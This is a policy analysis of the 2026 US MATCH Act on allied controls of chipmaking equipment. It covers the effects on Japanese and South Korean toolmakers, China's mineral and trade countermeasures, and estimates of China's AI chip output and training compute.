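Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the first text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April. Two Republican and two Democratic senators followed on 13 April with the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). A week later Baumgartner had a milder substitute ready, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In June he filed a similar text for the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). All four follow the same steps:

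1. Officials from the Commerce and State Departments identify the chokepoint equipment and the Chinese factories that need controls.
2. As soon as the bill becomes law, they start pressing allied governments to adopt matching controls.
3. By the deadline, they tell Congress which allies have done so.
4. The Commerce Department extends US controls to exports from any ally that has not.
5. It may lift those controls once the ally catches up. If officials later find that the ally has weakened its rules, the department has 60 days to reimpose them.

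Allies would have to adopt two kinds of control. A countrywide control would stop sales of chokepoint equipment to any Chinese-owned factory, whatever it makes. A facility control would stop sales of almost anything to particular factories, including those making advanced chips.

A machine or part is a chokepoint if no "country of concern" (these include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) makes a comparable one in high volume. Under the Senate bill, which defines this test most precisely, a Chinese alternative counts only if producers can meet 75% of current demand from all countries of concern and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's product. Chinese toolmakers could therefore supply nearly all of their home market and the control would still apply, because Samsung or TSMC would prefer a Japanese machine.

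The facility control is much broader. It covers any item that the United States could bring under its export rules, including foreign goods that contain any controlled American content or a chip made using American technology. Practically every chip is made that way, so the control covers practically every modern machine. It could also cover materials. If US officials could trace a Japanese photoresist to American technology, they could stop its sale to a restricted Chinese factory, even if it was an older grade that Japan has never put on its control list.

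The simplest way for the United States to enforce these controls on Japan would be to withdraw Japan's exemption from the December 2024 version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR). It could also restrict parts, and the bill tells officials to consider electrostatic chucks (which hold a wafer in place), lasers, optics and some radio-frequency generators. A Japanese toolmaker that buys such a part from an American supplier might have to promise not to put it in a machine for China. The Commerce Department would also write to the heads of companies in allied countries to explain their obligations and the penalties.

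### How the versions differ

| | House, 2 April | Senate, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review due | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Chinese firms listed by name | 15 | 5 | None | None |
| Policy on export licences | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
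| Servicing at restricted factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence |
| Foreign-owned plants already in China | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Expiry | After 5 years | None | After 5 years | After 5 years |

With the extension, allies would have had up to 240 days under the original bills and 300 under the later ones, a difference of only 60 days. If the president signed the June version on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 28 August 2027, or 27 October with the extension.

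Even without the names, the later House texts cover the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), because they refer to an earlier law restricting US government purchases of those companies' chips. They also cover every Chinese maker of chip-making equipment. But the original bills covered all facilities of Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong, and those of their affiliates and joint-venture partners. Under the substitute, the facility control would normally apply to a Huawei or Hua Hong factory only if it made advanced chips.

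The list of machines that officials must treat as chokepoints shrank too. The original bills included four kinds of equipment regardless of performance:

- immersion scanners
- cryogenic etchers, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures
- machines that deposit cobalt
- machines that etch or fill the vertical connections through stacked chips

The substitute still covers all immersion scanners but refers to American control lists for most other equipment. An amendment removed the blanket ban on cryogenic etchers but left the core proposals intact, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. This change probably helps Japanese sellers little. The machines are mainly used to make flash memory, and the leading Chinese producer, YMTC, could not buy them anyway under the facility control. Dropping the blanket rule for stacking equipment may matter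 more, because Chinese packaging companies could buy that equipment and the bill does not automatically restrict all of them.

If the bill keeps covering all immersion scanners, Japan would have to reverse one of its own decisions. METI took the less accurate scanners off its control list in September 2024, but the substitute covers them too, because it uses a US entry for immersion scanners and removes that entry's limit on overlay accuracy. Nikon would be the Japanese company most affected. Canon makes no immersion scanners, so it would lose sales mainly if officials classed its other machines as chokepoints or if its customers were restricted factories.

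A flaw in the House bill could hurt allies that comply. Officials can certify success only if all the allied supplier countries have adopted the controls. If the Netherlands had not, the Commerce Department would have to require US licences for servicing at every restricted factory, and the text does not limit this to Dutch machines. Tokyo Electron's engineers might then need American permission even after Japan had done everything Washington asked. The department could waive the requirement for Japan, but would not have to. The Senate bill avoids this problem by having each ally assessed separately.

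The June text also includes two concessions to allied governments. US officials would consult them in the review and could keep the certifications to Congress confidential. Confidentiality might make it easier for Japan to accept strict licensing without announcing it, much as it never published its 2023 understanding with the United States and the Netherlands.

### What Tokyo Electron could no longer sell

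Tokyo Electron shows how the controls would work, because it makes some equipment that nobody else can match and some that American rivals also make. The table uses the June text and assumes that either Japan adopts the controls or the United States imposes them.

| Sale or service | Japanese rules now | Under the June text |
|---|---|---|
| Coater for EUV photoresist, for any Chinese-owned factory | Licence, which METI may grant | Presumption of denial if officials class it as a chokepoint |
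| Ordinary coater, for a Chinese-owned factory making older chips | No licence unless METI intervenes | The same, unless officials class it as a chokepoint or the factory is restricted |
| Unlisted etcher or cleaner, for a Chinese-owned factory making advanced chips | No licence unless METI intervenes | Barred |
| The same machine, for any factory owned by SMIC, CXMT or YMTC | No licence unless METI intervenes | Barred |
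| Parts for a Chinese toolmaker such as Naura | Usually no licence if the part is unlisted | Barred |
| Repairs and adjustments at a restricted factory | Usually no licence | Licence |
| Machine for Samsung's existing plant in Xi'an | Licence if the machine is listed | Exempt from the new controls |

The largest uncertainty is over ordinary coaters, which Japan does not list and Chinese factories need for almost every patterned layer. Tokyo Electron has a Chinese competitor in coaters, Kingsemi, which the original House bill names. But Tokyo Electron has 91% of the world market, so it could hardly argue that advanced chipmakers see Kingsemi's machines as equivalent. If US officials classed all advanced coaters as chokepoints, Japan would have to withhold one of the few machines for which China has no good substitute.

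The facility control would also affect Tokyo Electron's other products. A factory that makes both old and new chips would count as advanced, so Tokyo Electron could not sell it even an ordinary cleaning machine. Nor could it sell to SMIC's factories for older chips, because the rule covers SMIC as a company. A small Chinese firm that makes chips for household appliances could still buy ordinary cleaning and etching machines.

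The exemption for foreign-owned plants would protect sales to Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China, as long as the plants existed when the bill became law and remained foreign-owned. The two companies would still need separate annual licences for American equipment. A new Korean plant in China would not be exempt from the countrywide control.

### Engineers inside Chinese factories

The servicing rules might have a faster effect than any ban on new machines. The technology newsletter ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Tokyo Electron and ASML keep full-time staff at chip factories to calibrate machines, swap parts and do preventive maintenance. American engineers have needed licences for this work at advanced Chinese factories since October 2022, but Japanese engineers generally have not.

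The bill would close this gap by defining servicing broadly, to include installation, repair, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process. A toolmaker therefore could not avoid the rule by keeping its engineers in Japan and helping the factory over a video link. Replacement parts would also need permission, because sending them to a restricted factory counts as an export.

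ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the machines would be inoperable within a year without this help. That may be true of some machines, but it seems too pessimistic for China's advanced factories as a whole. Chinese chipmakers have had since April 2026 to stock up on parts and train their own technicians, and they can hire former employees of foreign suppliers. They also kept producing after American engineers left in 2022, though that experience is only a partial guide. Japanese and Dutch engineers stayed, and a factory can lose a lot of output through poor maintenance without closing.

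Much depends on which licensing policy ends up in the bill. The original bills required officials to refuse servicing licences. The later House texts mostly require a licence without specifying how officials should decide, so Japan could in principle comply and still approve nearly every servicing visit. However, under one reporting clause, US officials would certify that they and their allies review servicing applications "under the same standard". The clause before it sets a presumption of denial for exports. A strict administration could read the two clauses together and demand the same presumption for servicing, while a lenient one could take the phrase to mean only that allies must treat applications consistently.

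### Whether South Korea counts

The diplomatic deadline applies only to an "allied supplier country", meaning one that produces at least one kind of chokepoint equipment and is not a country of concern. Japan qualifies because Nikon makes immersion scanners.

It is less clear whether South Korea meets the bill's definition. Memory chips do not count as chip-making equipment, but several Korean firms make deposition machines, and the American lists in the bill include some advanced deposition machines. In December 2024, the trade ministry said that few Korean companies made the machines affected by new US controls, which suggests that some did. The definition sets no minimum market share and also covers chokepoint components, so one Korean company making one listed machine or component would be enough.

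South Korea would therefore probably qualify, although US officials would decide. Its July 2026 proposal to control more deposition machines would help it meet the countrywide requirement, but not the facility requirement. For that, it would still have to stop Korean toolmakers from selling unlisted machines to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and require licenses for servicing. It may already have the legal power to restrict those buyers, because its rules on restricted end-users do not require a link to weapons.

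For machines that US rules already cover, the change might be smaller for South Korea than for Japan. The FDPR has applied to some Korean equipment since December 2024, whereas Japan is exempt and could lose that exemption. The facility control would be new for both. If US officials decided that South Korea did not qualify, Korean toolmakers could keep selling some unlisted machines to Chinese factories that their Japanese competitors could no longer supply. Congress is unlikely to want that result, which is another reason to expect officials to read the definition broadly.

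### The case for the bill and the allied objections

Supporters argue that the present controls are easy to evade and unfair to American companies. Pete Ricketts, the lead Senate sponsor, calls them "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that China bypasses through front companies (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). The countrywide control would address this problem well, because an exporter would not need to find out which Chinese company was really behind an order. The facility control would help less, since an unlisted machine could still reach SMIC through a buyer that officials had not identified.

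The fairness argument is also partly right, since American toolmakers lose sales that Japanese ones can still make. But protecting those sales is a commercial aim, and several clauses serve it directly. Officials may not extend an ally's deadline in a way that harms American companies' technology leadership relative to allied companies. Under another clause, the Act does not direct officials to impose unilateral controls that allies fail to match in practice.

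The MATCH Act's AI aim is directed at a rival. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Congressman Baumgartner's office, Representative Rich McCormick presents the bill as a way for the United States to "remain the global leader in the AI race". The bill would not limit how many machines Tokyo Electron sells in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, so it would not restrain AI development there.

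The Dutch government has objected most strongly, on grounds of sovereignty. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and "extra-jurisdictional", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. Five days later, the European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised serious concerns and said that allies should agree on controls through consultation, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) in the Dutch outlet IO+. IO+ also reports that Chinese customers provided about a fifth of ASML's net revenue.

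These objections do not rebut the sponsors' point that different rules leave gaps. The Netherlands could in principle close the gaps itself, and the bill would let it do so first. But a government has little room to bargain when it knows the other side will impose its preferred result after 240 days. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies Nikon and Canon, along with ASML, as primary targets, so Japan has grounds for the same complaint.

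Neither Tokyo nor Seoul appears to have taken a public position on the bill. Silence may be safest for Japan, because endorsing the bill would anger China and attacking it would strain relations with the United States, its main military ally. METI needed less than four months in 2023 to turn a draft list of equipment into binding rules, so it could probably extend the list within even the original 150-day deadline. But a general licence requirement for servicing might need a new law from parliament. The bill accepts other policies with the "same practical effect", which might let METI rely on warnings to individual companies instead.

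South Korea proposed its larger equipment list three months after Baumgartner introduced the bill. It may have been preparing for the bill, or only responding late to the 2024 American request.

### The defence bill

Congress normally passes a defence bill every year, so lawmakers can use it to pass measures that might not get a vote of their own. By July 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version of the MATCH Act with substantial support from both parties. The managers of the Senate's defence bill then included it in a package of amendments, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks' office. Technology companies opposed it, and the administration had not publicly taken a position.

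The measure gained support on 3 December, when Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip proposals, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). American Compass, a conservative think tank, urged House leaders to keep the proposals in the final bill.

On the morning of 8 December, IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might slip to 2027 if negotiators could not amend it in time. The Dutch trade minister was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to try to stop it. But the House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a later time stamp, 5:30 p.m. on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report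 that the text includes the MATCH Act and that the House could vote within the week.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said negotiators had softened the measure. He thought it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. Passage in 2026 looks more likely from the later report than from Gallego's remarks, but both chambers still had to approve the bill, and opponents could still seek changes. If Congress drops the measure, its sponsors can try again in 2027, and the Commerce Department can tighten the FDPR in the meantime.

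## China's countermeasures and the cost of restricting sales

China can retaliate against Japan and South Korea for restricting chip technology mainly by buying less from their chip industries, which sell much of their output to China, or by limiting the supply of minerals their factories need. Since 2023 it has relied mostly on minerals. But China's official reasons for most of its measures have not concerned chips, and in several cases those are probably the real reasons.

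### Gallium and germanium

In July 2023 China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August, citing national security. Gallium is used in power chips and in lasers that carry data between servers, and germanium in optical fibre and some of the newest transistors. China produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium, so foreign buyers had few alternatives.

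A report that month on the Japanese news platform Nordot described the licences as apparent retaliation for American chip controls. It also mentioned a backlash in China against Japan's rule on 23 types of equipment, which took effect on 23 July. The timing fits both explanations. China's licence rule, like Japan's rule, covered every destination, so China could put pressure on Japan without naming it.

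China's next step was more clearly linked to chip controls. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced its restrictions on HBM, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It later suspended the ban, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The suspension does not remove the 2023 licence requirement, which still applies to Japanese and Korean buyers.

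### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into powerful magnets. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, China began requiring case-by-case export licences for seven of them. These include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures, and yttrium, which toolmakers use in coatings that protect the inside of etching machines. China's commerce ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, but the sweeping tariffs President Trump had announced two days earlier are a likelier trigger than any chip control.

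In October 2025 China extended its export controls to five more rare earths and some processing technology, and claimed authority over certain foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. A Japanese company that made magnets with Chinese dysprosium could have needed China's permission to sell them to a toolmaker in South Korea. Global Rift compares this claim of authority with US controls on foreign-made chips.

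MOFCOM's notice also required individual review when the rare earths were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials for producing either, and when they were for research on AI with potential military uses. MOFCOM said foreign organisations had been passing Chinese rare earths on to military users. But ten days before the notice, the United States had extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and it paused that rule when China paused the October measures. This sequence is the best evidence that China uses minerals to bargain over technology controls, although the bargaining was with Washington.

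The pause in China's new rare earth controls followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in South Korea. It was due to last a year, and on 9 November 2026 China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licences remain in force. Japanese and Korean companies benefit from the pause, but their governments were not parties to the deal and cannot keep it in place. If the MATCH Act became law in December, China would have an obvious opportunity to respond when the pause expires a few weeks later.

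### The dispute over Taiwan

China's measures against Japan in 2026 stem instead from a dispute over Taiwan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan (ABC News, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures*, 2026). On 6 January 2026 MOFCOM cited her remarks when it banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to Japan's armed forces or for any purpose that would strengthen them. On 24 February it restricted individual Japanese organisations, including a shipbuilding company in the Mitsubishi Heavy Industries group.

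On 29 June China restricted 40 more Japanese entities. According to Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026), 20 may no longer receive any dual-use goods from China, even through a foreign reseller. The other 20 are on a watch list because China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said it could not verify who would use the goods or for what.

A company on the watch list can still buy from China, but its suppliers cannot use general licences and must submit a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military. Officials also have no deadline for deciding, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). Japan used a similar method against South Korea in 2019.

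MOFCOM said the June measures were meant to curb Japan's "neo-militarism" and, according to China Daily, its pursuit of nuclear weapons. The targets fit that explanation, since they include the National Institute for Defense Studies, research centres for ground, naval and air systems, and Mitsubishi defence contractors. The Chinese experts cited in *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026) also connect the measures to Japan's military policy. OKI Circuit Technology, which makes circuit boards, is on the watch list, but that is weak evidence of a connection to chip controls. If China had wanted to punish Japan for those controls, Tokyo Electron would have been a more obvious target.

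The restrictions may still hurt civilian companies. At a foreign ministry briefing the same day, a reporter said Japanese business groups were complaining of disruption to civilian purchases of rare earths. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that law-abiding companies had nothing to worry about, according to Global Times' *Law-abiding and trustworthy Japanese entities have no need to worry* (2026). Neither side gave figures, so the size of the disruption is unclear.

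### The deposits on dichlorosilane

The measure closest to chip-making is about a Japanese export to China. Dichlorosilane is a gas whose molecules each contain one silicon atom, two hydrogen atoms and two chlorine atoms. Chip factories use it to deposit thin films. They pass it over a hot wafer, where it breaks down and leaves silicon behind:

SiH₂Cl₂ → Si + 2HCl

The machine then pumps out the hydrogen chloride. If the factory adds ammonia, it gets silicon nitride instead, a hard insulator that protects parts of the chip during etching:

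3SiH₂Cl₂ + 4NH₃ → Si₃N₄ + 6HCl + 6H₂

Both logic and memory chips need such films, and impurities in the gas can end up in the films. ABC News reports that many companies compete in the global dichlorosilane market, but that Japan leads in the ultrapure grades that chip factories need.

Since 8 September 2026, Chinese importers have had to leave cash deposits with customs when they buy the gas from Shin-Etsu Chemical or other Japanese exporters. The deposits can be up to 99.2% of the purchase's value. The measure is provisional until MOFCOM makes a final ruling.

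The official reason is dumping, which means selling abroad for less than the normal price at home. MOFCOM calculated dumping margins of 80.8% to 99.2%. A margin near 100% means that the normal price was about twice the export price. MOFCOM also found that the imports had harmed Chinese producers, and said those producers had requested the investigation, according to Global Times' *China finds dumping of Japan-origin dichlorosilane imports in preliminary probe* (2026).

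MOFCOM opened the case on 7 January, one day after its ban on military exports to Japan. The two seem connected, though Chinese producers would have needed time to prepare a complaint. ABC News describes the investigation as one of several measures against Japan in a dispute that began over Taiwan. No similar evidence links the case to Japan's equipment controls.

Stan (2026), in *China hits Japanese chip chemical with 99.2% duty*, interprets the deposits as a way to restrict chip supply without using export controls. But the supply at risk is mostly China's own, because Chinese factories have to pay more or find another source. Li (2026), in *China's up to 99.2% anti-dumping duty on Japan DCS*, expects the deposits to speed up the switch to Chinese suppliers. The measure therefore resembles industrial protection as much as retaliation. It could also make any future Japanese ban on exporting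 the gas less effective, since China would already have replaced some of its Japanese supply.

### Sales that Japan and South Korea could lose

Five large Japanese chip toolmakers sold 1.47 trillion yen of equipment in China in the year to March 2026, 12% less than the year before. This was their first combined decline on record, according to 齐 (2026), *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%*, which relays figures from Nikkei Asia. Sales fell by nearly 20% at Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai Electric, the three that make wafer-processing machines.

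South Korean toolmakers are smaller but have depended even more on China. 快科技's *长鑫存储不再买单！韩系半导体设备商在华营收暴跌超40%* (2026) gives figures from the filings of Jusung Engineering, which makes deposition machines, and PSK, which makes machines that strip used photoresist. The table shows China's share of sales at three companies.

| Company | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | 50% (April–June 2024) | 27% (January–March 2026) |
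| Jusung Engineering | 84.6% (2024) | 31% (January–June 2026) |
| PSK | 43.1% (2024) | 20.1% (2025) |

These declines do not seem to be Chinese retaliation. On a 2025 earnings call, Tokyo Electron's managers attributed an early part of the drop to shipments brought forward and a peak in investment by new Chinese chipmakers (*TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*). 快科技 blames slower investment by the Chinese memory maker CXMT and competition from Chinese toolmakers, which already supply half of the photoresist-stripping machines China buys.

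China's market for chipmaking equipment was almost unchanged in 2025 at $49.3 billion, about 37% of the world total, but Chinese suppliers took a larger share of it. Their share of spending on wafer-processing machines rose from 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025, and their share in etching rose from 10% to 37%, according to 芯智讯 (2026), in *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”*. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, gives a higher overall figure for 2025, possibly because it counts machines rather than spending or includes other kinds of equipment.

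For now, AI demand elsewhere more than makes up for the lost sales. In December 2025 Tokyo Electron's finance chief said that equipment for advanced chips would offset the decline in China, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025). In October 2026 the company forecast an 87% rise in operating profit to 1.17 trillion yen, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026). That is an increase of about 540 billion yen, whereas the five toolmakers' sales in China had fallen by only about 200 billion yen the year before.

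Tighter controls would therefore hurt Tokyo Electron less today than they would have in 2024. The 27% share is also close to an upper limit on the direct loss, because even the MATCH Act would let the company sell some machines to China. But the loss would be harder to absorb if AI spending slumped, and a smaller company like Jusung has less other business to make up for lost sales.

South Korea's larger exposure to Chinese retaliation is in chips. China and Hong Kong bought well over half of its chip exports around 2022, though the share is probably lower now that so much expensive HBM goes to Taiwan. China would also find it hard to boycott Korean memory during a shortage, since CXMT is still too small to replace the Korean supply. Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China are easier targets because the companies cannot move them.

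### Minerals and pressure on Seoul

In 2010, during a dispute over islands in the East China Sea, China held back rare-earth shipments to Japan. Japan then paid for new supplies in Australia, built up stocks and found ways to use less. It reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%, but alternatives to Chinese dysprosium and terbium are still scarce. South Korea had no such shock in 2010 and is probably less prepared.

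Chipmakers need only small amounts of most of these minerals, so they can stockpile them, but carmakers need far more for electric motors. Retaliation against a chip control could therefore do most of its damage to carmakers. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Toyota had privately warned Japanese officials about this danger.

China does not appear to have announced any measure against South Korea over chip controls, but it has pressured Korean companies that work with the United States. In April 2025 the Korea Economic Daily reported that China had warned Korean manufacturers not to sell products containing Chinese rare earths to American defence companies. In October 2025 China sanctioned five American subsidiaries of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean for assisting a US investigation into Chinese shipping, and suspended the sanctions a month later. South Korea may have escaped direct punishment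 over chips because it has restricted so little.

### Deterrence or closer ties with Washington

The clearest evidence on whether threats work comes from Japan, which extended its control list despite them. In the same September 2024 report, Bloomberg said that Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chip-making equipment. Within five months, METI proposed the additions that took effect in May 2025.

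China's countermeasures may have limited how far Japan went in restricting sales, since Japan has still not matched the American rules on servicing and unlisted equipment. But toolmakers would lose money from such rules even if China did nothing, and Japanese law is also an obstacle, so it is hard to tell how much of Japan's restraint comes from fear of Chinese retaliation.

The opposite argument is that retaliation pushes Japan and South Korea towards Washington. A government that China is already punishing over Taiwan needs American protection more, and the United States wants chip controls from its allies. Such a government also gains less from restraint on chips if the punishment will continue anyway. China Daily writes that the February measures failed to deter Japan, though it is referring to Japan's military policy, not chip controls.

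Chip policy shows little sign of this effect so far. The changes METI proposed in autumn 2026 were minor for chips, and Japan has not publicly supported the MATCH Act. South Korea proposed its longer equipment list two weeks after China's June measures against Japan, which suggests the measures did not badly frighten Seoul. But American pressure explains the proposal better than anger on Japan's behalf does.

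The prospect of Chinese countermeasures and lost sales probably affects how Japan and South Korea design controls more than whether they adopt them. Both governments have reason to avoid naming China and to leave officials room to approve sales. Lost sales will probably become a weaker deterrent, because Chinese chipmakers are replacing foreign machines whether or not Japan restricts them. Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) reports that US-led restrictions have sped up the growth of Chinese toolmakers. China's threat to restrict mineral exports will last longer, because new mines and refineries take years to build.

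## Whether the controls have slowed AI

Chinese chipmakers had months of warning before the Japanese and Dutch equipment controls of 2023 and used the time to buy machines. In June and July 2023, China imported $5 billion of chip-making equipment, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools*. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Among June's imports from Japan, purchases of steppers, which project circuit patterns onto wafers, rose 137% to $62.4 million, and those of etching and stripping machines rose 370% to $44.4 million, according to the South China Morning Post.

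Some of this was ordinary equipment that no ally planned to restrict, so not all of the increase was stockpiling. But a scanner that arrived in June 2023 is probably still in use, so a control on new machines takes effect slowly.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the US controls are aimed at AI more than at chips. The controls slow Chinese AI only if they reduce China's supply of advanced chips, this leaves its laboratories with less computing power, and their models are worse as a result. The evidence is strongest for the first of these effects and weakest for the last.

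### Equipment sales to China

Japanese sales to China rose after Japan's controls took effect. China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue grew from 24% to 43% within a year because Chinese factories were buying so much older equipment, according to Fortune (2023). In 2024 China imported $47.1 billion of chip equipment, including $14.3 billion from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). Figures from Envalith imply that Tokyo Electron still sold about 830 billion yen of goods and services in China in the year to March 2026, a third of its total.

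These totals are a poor test of the controls because they include machines that Japan never restricted. A Chinese company that cannot get a listed machine for advanced chips may spend the money on unlisted ones for older chips. The number of licences METI has refused would be a better test, but it does not seem to be public.

Customs data also understate American sales. China imported only about $2 billion of equipment directly from the United States in 2025, according to Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. But the three largest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years. The gap exists partly because they now build many machines in Singapore and Malaysia. American firms therefore probably still sell China at least as much as Japanese firms do, despite the stricter American rules.

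Chinese toolmakers are replacing foreign suppliers faster in some kinds of machine than in others. ChinaTalk rates Chinese etching and deposition tools at or near the level advanced chips require. But in lithography, China's main supplier is still testing an immersion scanner for 28-nanometre chips, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026).

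### Advanced chips without EUV

SMIC, China's leading maker of advanced processors, has no EUV machines, so it needs several exposures for each fine layer, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. Epoch thinks China is unlikely to have EUV machines of its own before 2030.

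SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, is not public, but Epoch gives an illustration. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, then

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the chip's area. Suppose that 70% of SMIC's phone processors work, each with an area of 137 square millimetres. The same defect rate would give a yield of 35% for a 400-square-millimetre chip and only 18% for one of 665. Those are roughly the sizes of the processor chips in Huawei's Ascend 950 and in its predecessor, the Ascend 910C. Epoch thinks Huawei probably chose smaller chips for the 950 to get more working ones from SMIC.

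Estimates of China's advanced chip output differ widely. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) puts the whole country's output of such chips at under 20,000 wafers in February 2026, presumably per month. Hua Hong, the second Chinese company to reach 7 nanometres, may add several thousand wafers a month by the end of the year, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

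Even the low estimate would be enough for Huawei's AI chips. A wafer has room for about 140 chips of 400 square millimetres. At a yield of 35%, about 50 work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s, since each uses two. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would need roughly 3,600 wafers a month. At half that yield, they would still need less than half of the country's output. SMIC's customers also want phone chips, but processors do not seem to be the main shortage.

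### From memory stacks to a training run

The main shortage is HBM. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, before US restrictions on HBM took effect. Samsung supplied roughly 11.4 million of the stacks China stockpiled, according to research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*.

Epoch's assumptions make it possible to work out how many accelerators the stockpile could still support at the start of 2026:

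1. The 13 million stacks held 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million gigabytes in total. Huawei got about 80% of this, or 166 million.
2. Huawei used about 122 million gigabytes to make 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. It had about 45 million left, equivalent to 2.8 million stacks.
3. An Ascend 910C holds 128 gigabytes. One package in five fails, so each working accelerator uses up 160 gigabytes. The remaining memory was therefore enough for 280,000 accelerators.

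A system of 384 Ascend processors performs about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, or about 7.8 × 10^14 per processor. Suppose a laboratory linked all 280,000 and ran them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 30% of their peak speed:

280,000 × 7.8 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 140 times the training compute that Scher and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek-R1. This figure is an upper limit, because no Chinese laboratory is likely to have all these chips in one place, and Huawei's software is a serious obstacle. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

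Still, the calculation suggests that the HBM shortage does not rule out one very large training run. The shortage matters more for a laboratory's other uses of its chips, such as testing new methods and serving customers.

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The table shows its estimates of Huawei's chip production that year by source of memory. The last column gives the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic as those chips.

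| Memory | Accelerator | Number | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

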